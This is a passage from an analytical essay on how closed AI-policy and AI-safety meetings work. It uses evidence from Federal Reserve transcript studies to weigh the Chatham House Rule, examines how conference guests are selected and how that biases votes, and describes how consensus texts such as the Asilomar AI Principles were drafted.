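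The transcripts also support the first premise of the argument for candour. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read them and coded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposals. Members formally voted against him 7.5% of the time but disagreed with him in around 30% of their statements about short-term interest rates. Some may have changed their minds before the vote or wanted the committee to look united, but outsiders who saw only the votes would have badly underestimated the disagreement. Meade mentions a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late nineteenth century, where justices dissented in 9% of official decisions and in 40% of their private votes.

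Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data to compare discussions before and after the discovery, across 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. In a summary reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), they report that members became less likely to challenge Greenspan once they knew the public would read their words. Their working paper, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), had found this both for current interest rates and for which way the committee leaned on future policy.

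Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, give an idea of the size of the effect from a much longer record of 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They count a member as disagreeing if his recommended interest rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change, and their rate fell by about 10 percentage points afterwards. The rate for presidents fell by about 4 points.

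This is the best support here for the convenors' argument. Members disagreed less even though publicity would come only after five years. A guest at an AI workshop who might be quoted in the next day's newspaper would presumably be even more careful.

One weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that other things also changed in the 1990s. The economy was different, and central bankers may have had less to disagree about. The Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. The Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interjections.

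Hansen and colleagues addressed much of this by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Their main analysis covers only the 19 members serving when the news broke, and follows them for up to four years before and after. The table gives the results for the part of the meeting where members debate what policy to adopt. The last column shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

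| Measure per member | Average change after the discovery | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

Members spoke at greater length but less often, and asked fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues think members were reading out prepared remarks instead of arguing back and forth as they once had. Newcomers changed most, which fits the idea that concern for reputation caused the change. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up discovery date in October 1990, almost all the effects disappeared.

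The evidence that publicity made newcomers hide their opinions is much weaker than the evidence that it made the meetings stiffer. Hansen and colleagues used the topics members discussed to estimate how likely they were to disagree with Greenspan. By this measure, newcomers became 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with him. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the language into 70 topics instead of 40. Using Meade's direct coding of who disagreed, they found a difference in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant.

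### Did members say less, or prepare better?

Publicity also seems to have led newcomers to prepare more, a benefit that Holmström's model predicts. At the start of each meeting, members describe the state of the economy in remarks they have had weeks to prepare. After 1993, newcomers used more numbers in these remarks than veterans did and covered a wider range of subjects.

To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how closely other members' later remarks matched the subjects that member had raised. Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, both over the committee and over Greenspan. Their influence on what Greenspan said at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the measure of similarity. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

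That conclusion is open to some doubt, because newcomers also began to talk more like everyone else in the policy debate. If the committee discusses much the same subjects at each meeting, a member who sticks to those subjects will score as influential without having influenced anyone, because others will raise them next time anyway. This explains the gains within a single meeting less well, because newcomers had broadened the subjects of their opening remarks. But those gains are statistically weaker. Four of the six estimates are not significant at the 5% level, compared with one of the six for influence on the next meeting.

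Iaryczower and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They built a mathematical model of how members choose between higher and lower interest rates, fitted it to the recommendations, and used it to estimate how often members would have been right with and without publicity. They found that publicity would have made members right more often overall and in recessions, but less often in booms. In the model, publicity helped mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their personal leanings towards higher or lower rates.

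This finding is awkward for anyone who treats candour as the aim of a meeting, because a member who keeps a prejudice to himself when the public is listening is less candid but gives better advice. At a closed meeting on AI, a guest from industry may feel free to admit that his company's safety tests are poor. A convenor who values that candour has to accept that the guest may also feel free to dismiss a safety rule because it would be a nuisance to him, which he would have been ashamed to do in public.

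The studies disagree on who reacted most. Iaryczower and colleagues estimated that governors typically care more about their reputations than presidents do, and found that governors' disagreement fell further. Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out. Perhaps governors stopped challenging the chairman while presidents rewrote their speeches, but neither paper settles this.

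### Fear of people in the room

The Fed evidence on c_in is less encouraging for the Rule. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) studied meetings from 1966 to 1990, before the members learned of the transcripts. Members who dissented had significantly less influence on policy at later meetings. Nobody on the committee expected the transcripts to be published, so publication cannot have caused this penalty, and the chair and the other members were enough to produce it.

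Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said that a young regional president with a career to make and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". The governors sit on the committee and must also approve the appointment of regional presidents. A researcher who disagrees with a funder at a workshop is in much the same position, and keeping her name out of the newspapers would not help her.

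Confidentiality can also fail when the real discussion moves elsewhere. Swank and colleagues argue that members who must debate in public will settle their differences informally beforehand, over dinner or in a colleague's office. If everybody attends, publicity has achieved nothing. If only some attend, they settle matters without the others' knowledge, which is typically worse than an ordinary closed meeting. They conclude that part of the Fed's deliberation moved into such gatherings after 1993. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents did not get these visits, so Hansen and colleagues doubt that informal talks explain their results, which held for presidents alone.

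If AI experts are going to talk frankly in small groups anyway, convenors can fairly argue that a closed meeting at least lets more people hear them. But guests who are afraid of someone in the main session will still save their remarks for private conversations outside it.

None of these studies tests the Chatham House Rule itself. The Fed published everything, with names, after a delay, whereas the Rule lets participants share what was said immediately, but without names. The committee also met eight times a year, so its members had to keep working together, while some guests at an AI workshop will never meet again.

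The Fed studies cannot show what silent members really thought. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter can give each subject private information and see whether she shares it. Fehrler and Hughes ran such an experiment on transparency in committees, which Hansen and colleagues cite as further evidence that publicity makes people conform. But laboratory subjects have less at stake than an engineer at a frontier developer who could lose her job, since they risk only a small payment.

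### The postdoc and the professor

The evidence from AI meetings is mostly anecdotal. The best-known story comes from the January 2017 Asilomar conference, which the blogger Scott Alexander attended and described in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on Slate Star Codex. One of the most popular talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker described a postdoc who had worked on the subject in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out. The postdoc later learned that the professor was also working on it in secret, for fear of everyone else.

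If the story is true, it illustrates the first premise well, because two people who worked together both hid an opinion that each could safely have told the other. It gives much less support to the rest of the argument. The postdoc was afraid of his own professor. If they had attended a workshop together, the professor would have heard whatever the postdoc said, so the Rule would not have protected the postdoc from the one person he feared. The professor feared his colleagues in the field, who are the people organisers invite to such workshops.

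Alexander does not explain how the two found out about each other, or suggest that a closed meeting had anything to do with it. He is also retelling a speaker's story about two people he does not name, so readers cannot check it.

The pair needed better information about c_in. Each overestimated how much honesty would hurt him because he misjudged the other. A meeting can correct such a mistake if respected people stand up and say they take the subject seriously. Alexander thought this was what the Asilomar conference did best. Well-known researchers heard other well-known researchers call for an end to the taboo, and heard the applause. He describes the result as common knowledge that everyone agreed on the value of the research, meaning that each guest knew it and knew that the others knew it too. He adds that the conference achieved this "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any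 such agreement actually existed".

The joke points to a real difficulty, which is that applause for one opinion makes it easier to voice and the opposite opinion harder. After that talk, a postdoc with a secret interest in AI safety would have found it easier to speak, but a professor who thought the subject a waste of money would have found it harder. Alexander reports that several of the eminent guests were publicly sceptical about superintelligence. The MIRI account of Puerto Rico is ambiguous in the same way. Its author was surprised by how fast a consensus formed, which could have happened because people finally felt free to admit their worries, or because the doubters looked around at the hosts and the donor and decided to say nothing. Organisers also tend to invite people who already care about the subject, which would produce a quick consensus without any change in candour.

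Names also matter in breaking a taboo. A young researcher who wants to know whether it is safe to work on AI risk will learn much more from a famous professor's signature than from a report that "a participant" approves of it. The 2015 open letter and the videos from the 2017 conference were public and carried names. Attribution quite possibly did more than confidentiality to make the subject respectable.

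Non-attribution may still have helped with the discussions in between. Alexander writes that the conference discouraged detailed accounts of who said what, so that guests would not worry about how others might report them. At lunch the guests debated a list of draft principles at their tables. Friends told him that some people rolled their eyes, others became very emotional, and some tables did everything short of coming to blows. These people were plainly not holding back, but academics also quarrel at open conferences, and Alexander's account doesn't show whether the guests would have been more polite on the record.

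His post also shows how little protection non-attribution can give. He praised the moderator at his table without naming him, but described him as a Harvard philosophy professor. A reader checked the participants' published biographies and suggested who it was. The remark was a compliment, so it presumably did no harm.

### How to test the Rule

All these stories lack a comparison group. Like workshop reports such as the one on the language model GPT-3, they record what people said at closed meetings, and nobody can know what the same people would have said in public. The guests may have been unusually frank to begin with, and the stories leave out those who kept quiet.

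A convenor could do better without much expense. Before the meeting, guests would answer a confidential questionnaire about matters on which people might hold back, such as whether their own employer takes safety seriously or whether the host's favourite line of research is any good. The convenor would then assign them at random to parallel sessions on the same questions:

- In the first kind of session, everything is on the record.
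- In the second, the Chatham House Rule applies.
- In the third, the Rule applies and guests also type their contributions on to a shared screen without names, so that even their neighbours do not know who wrote what.

Note-takers would count how many guests who gave an unpopular opinion in the questionnaire also expressed it in the session. If fear of outsiders keeps people quiet, the sessions under the Rule should be much franker than those on the record, and the anonymous screen should add little. If people mainly fear one another, the screen will make them much franker and the Rule will make little difference.

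The main obstacle to testing this is sample size. Suppose that 30% of guests with an unpopular opinion would voice it on the record and 50% would do so under the Rule. A researcher would need about 93 such guests in each kind of session to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual significance level. She would need more in practice, because people in the same session influence one another. A workshop of 40 is far too small, so several convenors would have to use the same questionnaire and pool their results.

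An easier but weaker version is an anonymous form at the end of any closed meeting. The convenor could ask guests whether they had held back an opinion and, if so, whether they were worried about people outside the room or inside it. People may not know or admit why they kept quiet, and the form would not show what the Rule had changed. But the answers would give a rough idea of how c_in compares with the harm from exposure to outsiders.

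Even the full experiment would miss people who refuse to attend any meeting that might put them on the record. To find out how many there are, a convenor could randomly vary the terms offered in the invitations and compare how many people accept each version.

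## How the people in the room are chosen

A convenor decides who is invited, and that choice can determine much of the meeting's outcome because guests arrive with most of their opinions already formed.

### Invitation and nomination

The simplest method is to invite people the organisers already know, or know of. An early example is the AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which Eric Horvitz commissioned as the association's president and chaired with Bart Selman in 2008–09. AAAI lists 25 panel members. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe them as leading AI researchers but do not explain why these 25 were invited and others of similar standing were not.

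Personal contacts can also bring in people whom formal criteria would not pick. In *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), a volunteer at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, recalls getting an email asking for help running the event. The volunteer could attend as a guest in exchange for spending part of the time keeping the talks in one room on schedule.

Horvitz later designed a more formal arrangement for Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee that recruits a new study panel every five years. The committee's membership rotates, so no one person picks every panel, although members will presumably still think first of people they know.

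Nominations widen the pool somewhat. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, the think tank that convenes The Curve, offers a form on which anyone can recommend a friend or colleague (*The Curve*, 2026). But people must have heard of the conference to fill it in, so the new names are likely to be friends of its existing audience.

### Application and screening

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, chooses participants for its Alignment Workshops mainly from people who ask to come. The workshops last a day or two and are for machine-learning researchers, with some policy specialists. FAR.AI has held them in New Orleans, San Francisco, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego and London, and most recently in Seoul on 6 July 2026. More than 200 people attended the London workshop on 2 and 3 March 2026, according to FAR.AI's report *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

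Anyone who wants a place fills in an "expression of interest" form. According to *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account of the London edition, applicants described their experience and interest in alignment, what they hoped to learn, and whom they wanted to meet. The newcomer was on a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that reportedly accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, yet only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop were invited. These figures are one guest's estimates, but they suggest that the screening was strict.

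A form like this tests motivation as well as ability. A distinguished researcher who thinks alignment is a waste of time probably wouldn't apply, and if she did, she would have trouble writing a good answer about what she hoped to learn.

FAR.AI keeps its workshops off the record by default, including both conversation at the venue and messages on the event's app (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). Journalists may attend with a press badge, but they need a participant's explicit consent to report what that person told them. Speakers in the main room can choose to go on the record. FAR.AI's *Events* page offers programmes, speakers' names and recordings of sessions from past workshops. At a separate closed event, the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, the organisers applied the Chatham House Rule to participants and an off-the-record policy to the press.

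The Curve is larger and less technical. The first edition, in 2024, had 220 participants, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). The organisers planned for 250 the next year but had 350, according to the institute's *Reflections on The Curve* (2025). The latest edition took place from 2 to 4 October 2026. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) puts attendance at "a few hundred", including AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists.

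The organisers call the event invitation-only, but people can apply for an invitation, and journalists go through the same process as everyone else. The Golden Gate Institute for AI looks for people who expect AI to be a transformative technology, are actively working to shape its course, excel in their own field, and are open to learning from others. An individual ticket for 2026 cost between $450 and $1,200, depending on how early the guest applied. The organisers offered discounts and, in rare cases, money for travel.

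One track of sessions at The Curve is under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers record some of the other sessions and post the videos. They also publish speakers' names, nearly 90 for 2026. Speakers can ask to publish their own talks, as with the video in *State of Open Models 2025* (2025).

### Reserved and purchased places

Governments tend to allocate places by country and by company, as the British government did for its summit at Bletchley Park and US senators did for their closed forums in 2023. The Curve doesn't advertise quotas of this kind, but its sponsors can buy a similar allocation.

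An undated sponsorship offer from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, written for an edition of about 250 people, listed four packages. One sponsor could pay $80,000 for 12 tickets and a session on the main stage. Three could pay $40,000 each for 6 tickets and a session on a secondary stage, and four could pay $20,000 each for 3 tickets and a session. The fourth package, with no limit on the number sold, offered one ticket for $8,000. If the Institute had sold all eight of the larger packages, it would have raised $280,000, and sponsors would have held 42 tickets, or about one place in six.

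The Institute describes the packages as flexible. It is unclear how many it sold, or whether the organisers screen a sponsor's guests as strictly as they screen applicants. If they don't, a company could send people who would not have got in on their own.

### The 2009 panel and the later guest lists

The AAAI panel is the best case for studying how the choice of participants affects a meeting, because it discussed much the same question as the Puerto Rico conference did six years later, but its members came away in a very different mood.

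AAAI asked the panel to review concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. It mentioned the writings of the statistician I. J. Good, who had raised the prospect of an intelligence explosion, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had predicted a "singularity", a point at which superhuman machines end the human era. The members worked in three groups by email and phone for several months. Then 19 of the 25 met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

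Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control, but they don't say how many panellists held each view. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and work out how likely its different forms were. The group that dealt with these concerns also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

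The 2009 and 2015 meetings had few guests in common, so differences between them do not show that AI researchers changed their minds. The Future of Life Institute published biographies of 77 people who attended in Puerto Rico in 2015, and only five of them had been on the 2009 panel: Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. (Horvitz helped to organise the conference but has no biography there.) Conn names more than 150 participants in the 2017 conference, of whom eight had been on the panel. Boden, Dietterich, Mitchell and Selman came again, and Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman joined them. In all, 9 of the 25 panellists are listed as guests at one or both of the later conferences. By comparison, 46 of the 77 people with biographies from 2015 returned in 2017.

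The newcomers included many people who already worried about AI. Of the 77 biographies from 2015, 18 mention holding a position at or helping to found one of four organisations concerned with AI risk or human extinction: the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and MIRI. None of the 18 had been on the AAAI panel. Vinge attended in 2015. In 2017 the speakers included Ray Kurzweil, whom Horvitz and Selman had named as the leading voice of the utopian version of the singularity. The panel had discussed both men's ideas, but neither was a member.

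The published lists name only the people who came, so some of the missing panellists may have been invited and declined. Even so, at least 72 of the 77 people profiled in 2015 were not on the earlier panel, so they had no opinion as panellists to change.

Technical progress is the obvious rival explanation. Horvitz and Selman wrote in 2009 that AI scientists openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing. In 2012 neural networks suddenly got much better at recognising images, in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, and in 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players. Any of these events could reasonably have made an expert less relaxed than in 2009.

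Progress also changed who counted as an expert. DeepMind did not exist in February 2009. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, which would not have made him an obvious choice for the AAAI panel. By 2015 it would have been odd to leave DeepMind off a list of leading AI researchers. A convenor who used the same criterion in 2015 as in 2009 would therefore have chosen a more worried group.

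There is little evidence about how individual panellists' views changed. In 2014 Horvitz still thought that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably matter more than the concerns some people had voiced, though he also proposed research on whether a dangerous superintelligence could arise. Selman's signing of the 2015 open letter looks more like a change of view, but the letter's requests went little beyond the research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems that the 2009 panel had already agreed would be valuable.

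How participants were chosen probably explains most of the difference in mood between the two meetings. Progress in AI helps explain why so many eminent researchers agreed to come to the second.

### What a vote in a selected room can show

A modest bias in the invitations can turn a minority of the field into a majority of the room. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 300 of them believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. An organizer invites 45 of the 300, or 15%, and 35 of the other 700, or 5%. If everyone accepts, believers make up 45 of the 80 guests, or 56%, compared with 30% of the field.

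In general, if a share p of the field holds a view, and its holders are k times as likely as other people to end up in the room, their share of the room is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With p at 0.3 and k at 3, this is 0.9 / 1.6, or 56%. The convenor may have arrived at this mix honestly, by inviting people whose work on the subject she had read, since most people who write about a danger believe in it. If believers are also twice as likely to accept the invitation, k rises to 6 and their share to 72%.

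The bias can also run the other way. Suppose a convenor looks for eminent people in a field where the worried people are mostly young or work outside universities, and are therefore only a third as likely to be chosen as the others. The same 30% of the field would then make up 12.5% of the room, or about three members of a panel of 25. Selection alone could therefore produce a sceptical panel in 2009 and a worried conference in 2015, even if nobody in the field changed their mind. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured k for any of the meetings described here.

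The formula also works backwards, from a vote to the opinion of the field:

| How much likelier holders of a view are to be in the room (k) | Share of the room, if 30% of the field holds the view | Share of the field, if 90% of the room votes for the view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 56% | 75% |
| 6 | 72% | 60% |
| 9 | 79% | 50% |

A lopsided vote can show what most of the field thinks even when the guest list favors one side. If 90% of a room supports a view, and people vote as they believe, then most of the field supports it too unless its supporters were more than nine times as likely as others to be there. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a 56% vote about which opinion is more common in the field. A vote against the side the guest list favors is more informative than either. If supporters of a view were three times as likely as others to be in the room, and only 40%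 of the room supports it, then about 18% of the field does.

In *Bending the Curve* (2025), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a real example from The Curve in 2025, where guests could mark their opinions on boards with pins. On one board, they rated how important AI would turn out to be. An 8 put AI on a par with electricity and the internet, a 9 with fire and agriculture, and a 10 with the rise of the human species. Of the dozens of pins, most were at 10, a handful were at 9, and one was at 8.

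The person who set up the board explained in a comment that the pin at 8, which Mowshowitz had taken for a lone dissenter's, was one of three dummy pins put there to show guests how the board worked. That person had expected some guests to choose lower numbers, but none did.

This result mostly shows that The Curve's organisers had applied their own criteria, since they had looked for people who expected AI to be transformative. It would be astonishing in a random sample of computer scientists. The answers on another board are a little more informative, because the admission criteria mention neither of the risks it covered. Guests said whether they worried more about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, or about deliberate misuse, and almost everyone answered "both".

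The same caution applies to attendees' impressions. Pariser writes that most people he spoke with at The Curve in 2026 seemed to accept a scenario in which AI agents set the research agenda in AI development by the end of 2027, though he warns that he saw only a small part of the event. His remark is good evidence of what people there were saying, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

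A vote among invited guests may be good evidence about AI. Some of the guests build the systems in question, and they may hold unusual opinions because they know things others don't. If their knowledge explains both their views and their invitations, the vote will be a worse guide to the field's opinion than a survey, but a better guide to the truth. It will be worse than a survey on both counts if they were invited because they share the convenor's worries. Readers can't tell from the vote which is the case, so they have to look at the guests' arguments.

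Some votes do not require a representative group of attendees. At the Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* in Berlin, attendees vote on which workshop project should receive $10,000. The opinions of absent researchers don't matter much here because the attendees are only awarding a prize.

### Why convenors select

Open registration would not remove the bias, because people who worry about AI are the most likely to sign up. An organiser who wants sceptics usually has to seek them out. The 2017 organisers got Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng to come, though neither was likely to have applied if that meant describing his interest in alignment. An invited group can therefore be more balanced than an open one, provided the organiser wants balance and knows who the sceptics are.

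Size is a more mundane reason. If 19 people share eight hours of discussion equally, as the AAAI panel might have, each can speak for about 25 minutes. With 350 people, each gets about 82 seconds. The Curve divides its attendees into smaller sessions, and Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* says many of the 2025 sessions took place in rooms the size of a living room. The organisers still have to turn people away because the building can't hold everyone.

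Selection may also help guests trust each other. The newcomer in London thought people were willing to talk to a stranger partly because everyone had "already passed a certain bar". The volunteer at The Curve believed that careful selection let guests from opposing camps lower their guard, and guessed that this was the most useful thing about the conference. If they are right, selection can reduce the harm that guests fear from other people in the room, which the Chatham House Rule cannot do. Both, however, had been admitted to the meetings they describe. Selection also gives guests a new reason to be agreeable if they depend on the organisers for their next invitation.

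### Objections and replies

A carefully chosen group may agree too easily. Many of the same specialists have attended these meetings for over a decade. Owain Evans was a doctoral student when he attended the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015. He also attended Asilomar in 2017 and spoke at the Alignment Workshops in both London and Seoul in 2026. *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) lists Victoria Krakovna on its programme committee. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute and attended both of its early conferences.

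The Curve's guests come from different political camps. In 2025 they included the president of the American Federation of Teachers, an editor at the right-wing programme *War Room*, and staff of frontier developers. Mowshowitz attended some sessions that treated AI as a fairly ordinary technology and avoided others, but the pins show almost no disagreement about AI's importance. Sabrina Ross of Meta, quoted in the Golden Gate Institute for AI's collection of reflections, noticed that the people who feared AI and the people who welcomed it often started from the same facts. A guest who disputed those facts would have been more useful to both sides than another who shared them.

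Polite discussion at these meetings may also leave guests badly prepared for public arguments. One participant in 2025, writing in *A Coalition For The Future*, was glad that few people at The Curve took cheap shots, and wondered how such a discussion would fare in public debate, where people have less and less patience for nuance.

Funding is a separate worry. Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Alexander Tamas, three of the sponsors Conn thanks for the 2017 conference, also took part in it. Daniel Dewey, who attended both conferences, had held a research fellowship at Oxford named after Tamas. Three of the eight AAAI panellists who came in 2017, Dietterich, Selman and Veloso, gave talks as winners of Future of Life Institute grants, so their presence is not evidence of independent support for the Institute's cause.

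It would also be wrong to assume that anyone had bought their opinions. All three were established professors before the grants existed, and researchers apply for money to study things that already interest them. Conferences also have to pay for food and rooms. The Golden Gate Institute says that sponsorship lets people attend who otherwise could not, and that it cares more about getting good people than about whether they can pay. That is a fair defence of taking sponsors' money, but it does not explain why sponsors should also get tickets and sessions. A convenor who needs to sell those could at least publish how many guests came on a sponsor's ticket.

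Whole countries can also go unrepresented. None of the 77 biographies from 2015 mentions a current post in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The AAAI panel had included Toru Ishida, from Japan, and Sarit Kraus, from Israel, but neither is in the photograph from Asilomar. At The Curve in 2026, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI seem to have been the only listed speakers from an organisation based in China.

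Convenors can answer that few people anywhere worked on AI risk in 2015, and that a small non-profit cannot fly in guests from every continent. The argument about travel is weaker when the convenor can move the meeting, as FAR.AI did when it held one in Seoul. The programme committee there consisted of Kimin Lee of KAIST in South Korea and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai. The speakers included Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute. The other nine listed speakers came from institutions in North America and Europe.

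## Agreed statements: letters, principles and consensus documents

Some convenors want their guests to agree on a text, and a consensus statement is worth little without names. Guests can sign one afterwards without giving up the non-attribution they were promised, because that promise covers only the discussion. Outsiders learn that a signatory accepts the final text, but not what she said about it during the meeting, even if she argued against much of it.

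Readers can learn something from who did not sign a statement. Suppose a convenor publishes a list of 100 guests, and 95 of them sign. Anyone who compares the two lists can name the other five, even though they have said nothing in public, and a funder may ask why they held out. If only 40 sign, a missing name means little, since plenty of people never get round to signing. A doubter therefore comes under more pressure to sign as more of her colleagues do. A convenor can avoid this by holding an anonymous vote or by publishing the text under the convenor's own name.

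### Drafting the Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of the Future of Life Institute's conference of January 2017. The organisers wanted to discover the AI community's shared vision for the technology, "should it exist". They describe their procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017):

1. Before the conference, the organisers reviewed existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how people should manage it.
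2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles.
3. They surveyed the attendees in advance, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They added several principles, reworded others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.
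6. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Most are one sentence long. Under principle 5, teams that develop AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and under principle 22, systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves would be subject to "strict safety and control measures."

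The guests had far more say in this text than in the 2015 open letter, which a few people had drafted before most guests saw it. The organisers still chose the starting list and decided which suggestions to merge. Their account omits the original list, the principles that failed and the votes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the guests changed. It also omits how many guests answered the final survey. If only 100 of 150 guests had answered, a principle could have passed with the support of 90, or 60% of the guests.

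### Platitudes and common knowledge

Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that, as he understood it, the lunchtime debate was meant to contribute to "a framework that would form a basis for creating a guideline". He thought most of the items were "generic platitudes", such as the idea that everybody should benefit from AI.

He jokingly compared the session to a sensory deprivation tank, where people with nothing to look at start to hallucinate. The comparison may explain why some tables nearly came to blows over sentences that hardly anyone would reject. When a sentence has little content, readers add their own meaning and then argue about what they added.

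The two accounts are compatible, since the organisers describe a procedure and Alexander describes sitting through part of it. But his account raises doubts about how carefully the guests could have considered each principle. Conn's programme allows an hour for lunch, so a table that went through 23 principles in that time would have had less than three minutes for each. The tables may have divided up the list, or continued in the two-hour breakout sessions after lunch on both full days. At Alexander's table, the moderator led the guests to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer, so a table's feedback may have depended partly on who was moderating. The final survey was a useful safeguard against this because it went to everyone.

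Alexander's remark that the conference created common knowledge of an agreement, whether or not the agreement existed, was about the value of alignment research, not the principles. Strictly speaking, he describes a shared belief that might be mistaken, since nobody can know something false. Such a belief can easily arise. For example, if every guest privately doubts the value of the research but claps politely when a famous speaker praises it, each could wrongly conclude from the applause that the others are convinced.

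A secret ballot would expose the mistake, because guests would answer without seeing one another's votes. The final survey came closest to this and is some evidence that the agreement was real, although the organisers do not say whether the answers were anonymous. Principle 2 is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including how to make systems robust and what values to align them with. If at least 90% supported that, most guests presumably saw some value in alignment research.

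Principle 21 is that planning for the risks of AI must be "commensurate with their expected impact". A guest who expects no catastrophe can sincerely support this without planning for one. Alexander was probably wrong if he meant that the guests did not agree at all, but right to suspect that they agreed less than the applause suggested.

### What a high threshold removes

The level of support a statement needs determines whose opinion limits its strength. Suppose guests are voting on the minimum share of AI research money that should go to safety, and the highest figure each would accept is spread evenly from 0% to 20%. Half of them would support 10%, so under a simple majority the guest in the middle sets the figure. A 90% threshold would lower it to 2%, the most that a guest near the reluctant end of the range would accept, and unanimity would lower it to zero.

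The convenor can also leave the figure out, as the organisers did in principle 2. A high threshold encourages this kind of vagueness, particularly when the guests can choose between competing versions of a principle, because a vaguer version loses fewer votes.

Two researchers who signed the principles, for example, drew nearly opposite lessons from Principle 19, "Capability Caution". It states that because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Dan Weld agreed with it as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an imminent danger, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

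Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, defended this sort of vagueness. When the technology site Gizmodo asked him about the principle that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", he replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as how to make them faster and stronger. That is a reasonable aim for a young field, but if a company can interpret a principle as it likes, it is hard to accuse the company of breaking it.

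Vague wording can also hide an omission. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but does not address data that others collect about them. Data collected by others is at least as important to anyone worried about surveillance.

The threshold applied to each principle separately, so the result doesn't show how many guests supported the whole list. In a room of 150, up to 15 people could reject a principle without stopping it, and a different 15 could reject the next. If every principle had exactly 90% support and the objections were independent of one another, only about 9% of the guests would have supported all 23. That share would have been 90% if the same 15 people had objected every time. Support may also have been much higher than 90% for most principles. The organisers could publish the share of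 guests who supported every principle without identifying anyone.

A statement that only its supporters sign does not need to satisfy reluctant guests. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The letter has more than 106,000 signatures by the Institute's count. Principle 23, by contrast, accepts the development of superintelligence provided it serves widely shared ideals and benefits all humanity. Eight years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but it is hard to imagine 90% of attendees endorsing a prohibition at a meeting that included the heads of several AI laboratories.

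Diplomats often face an even higher threshold for agreement because they work by consensus. Shaw, Herzog and Potter report in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from the draft. They still could not agree on a final document.

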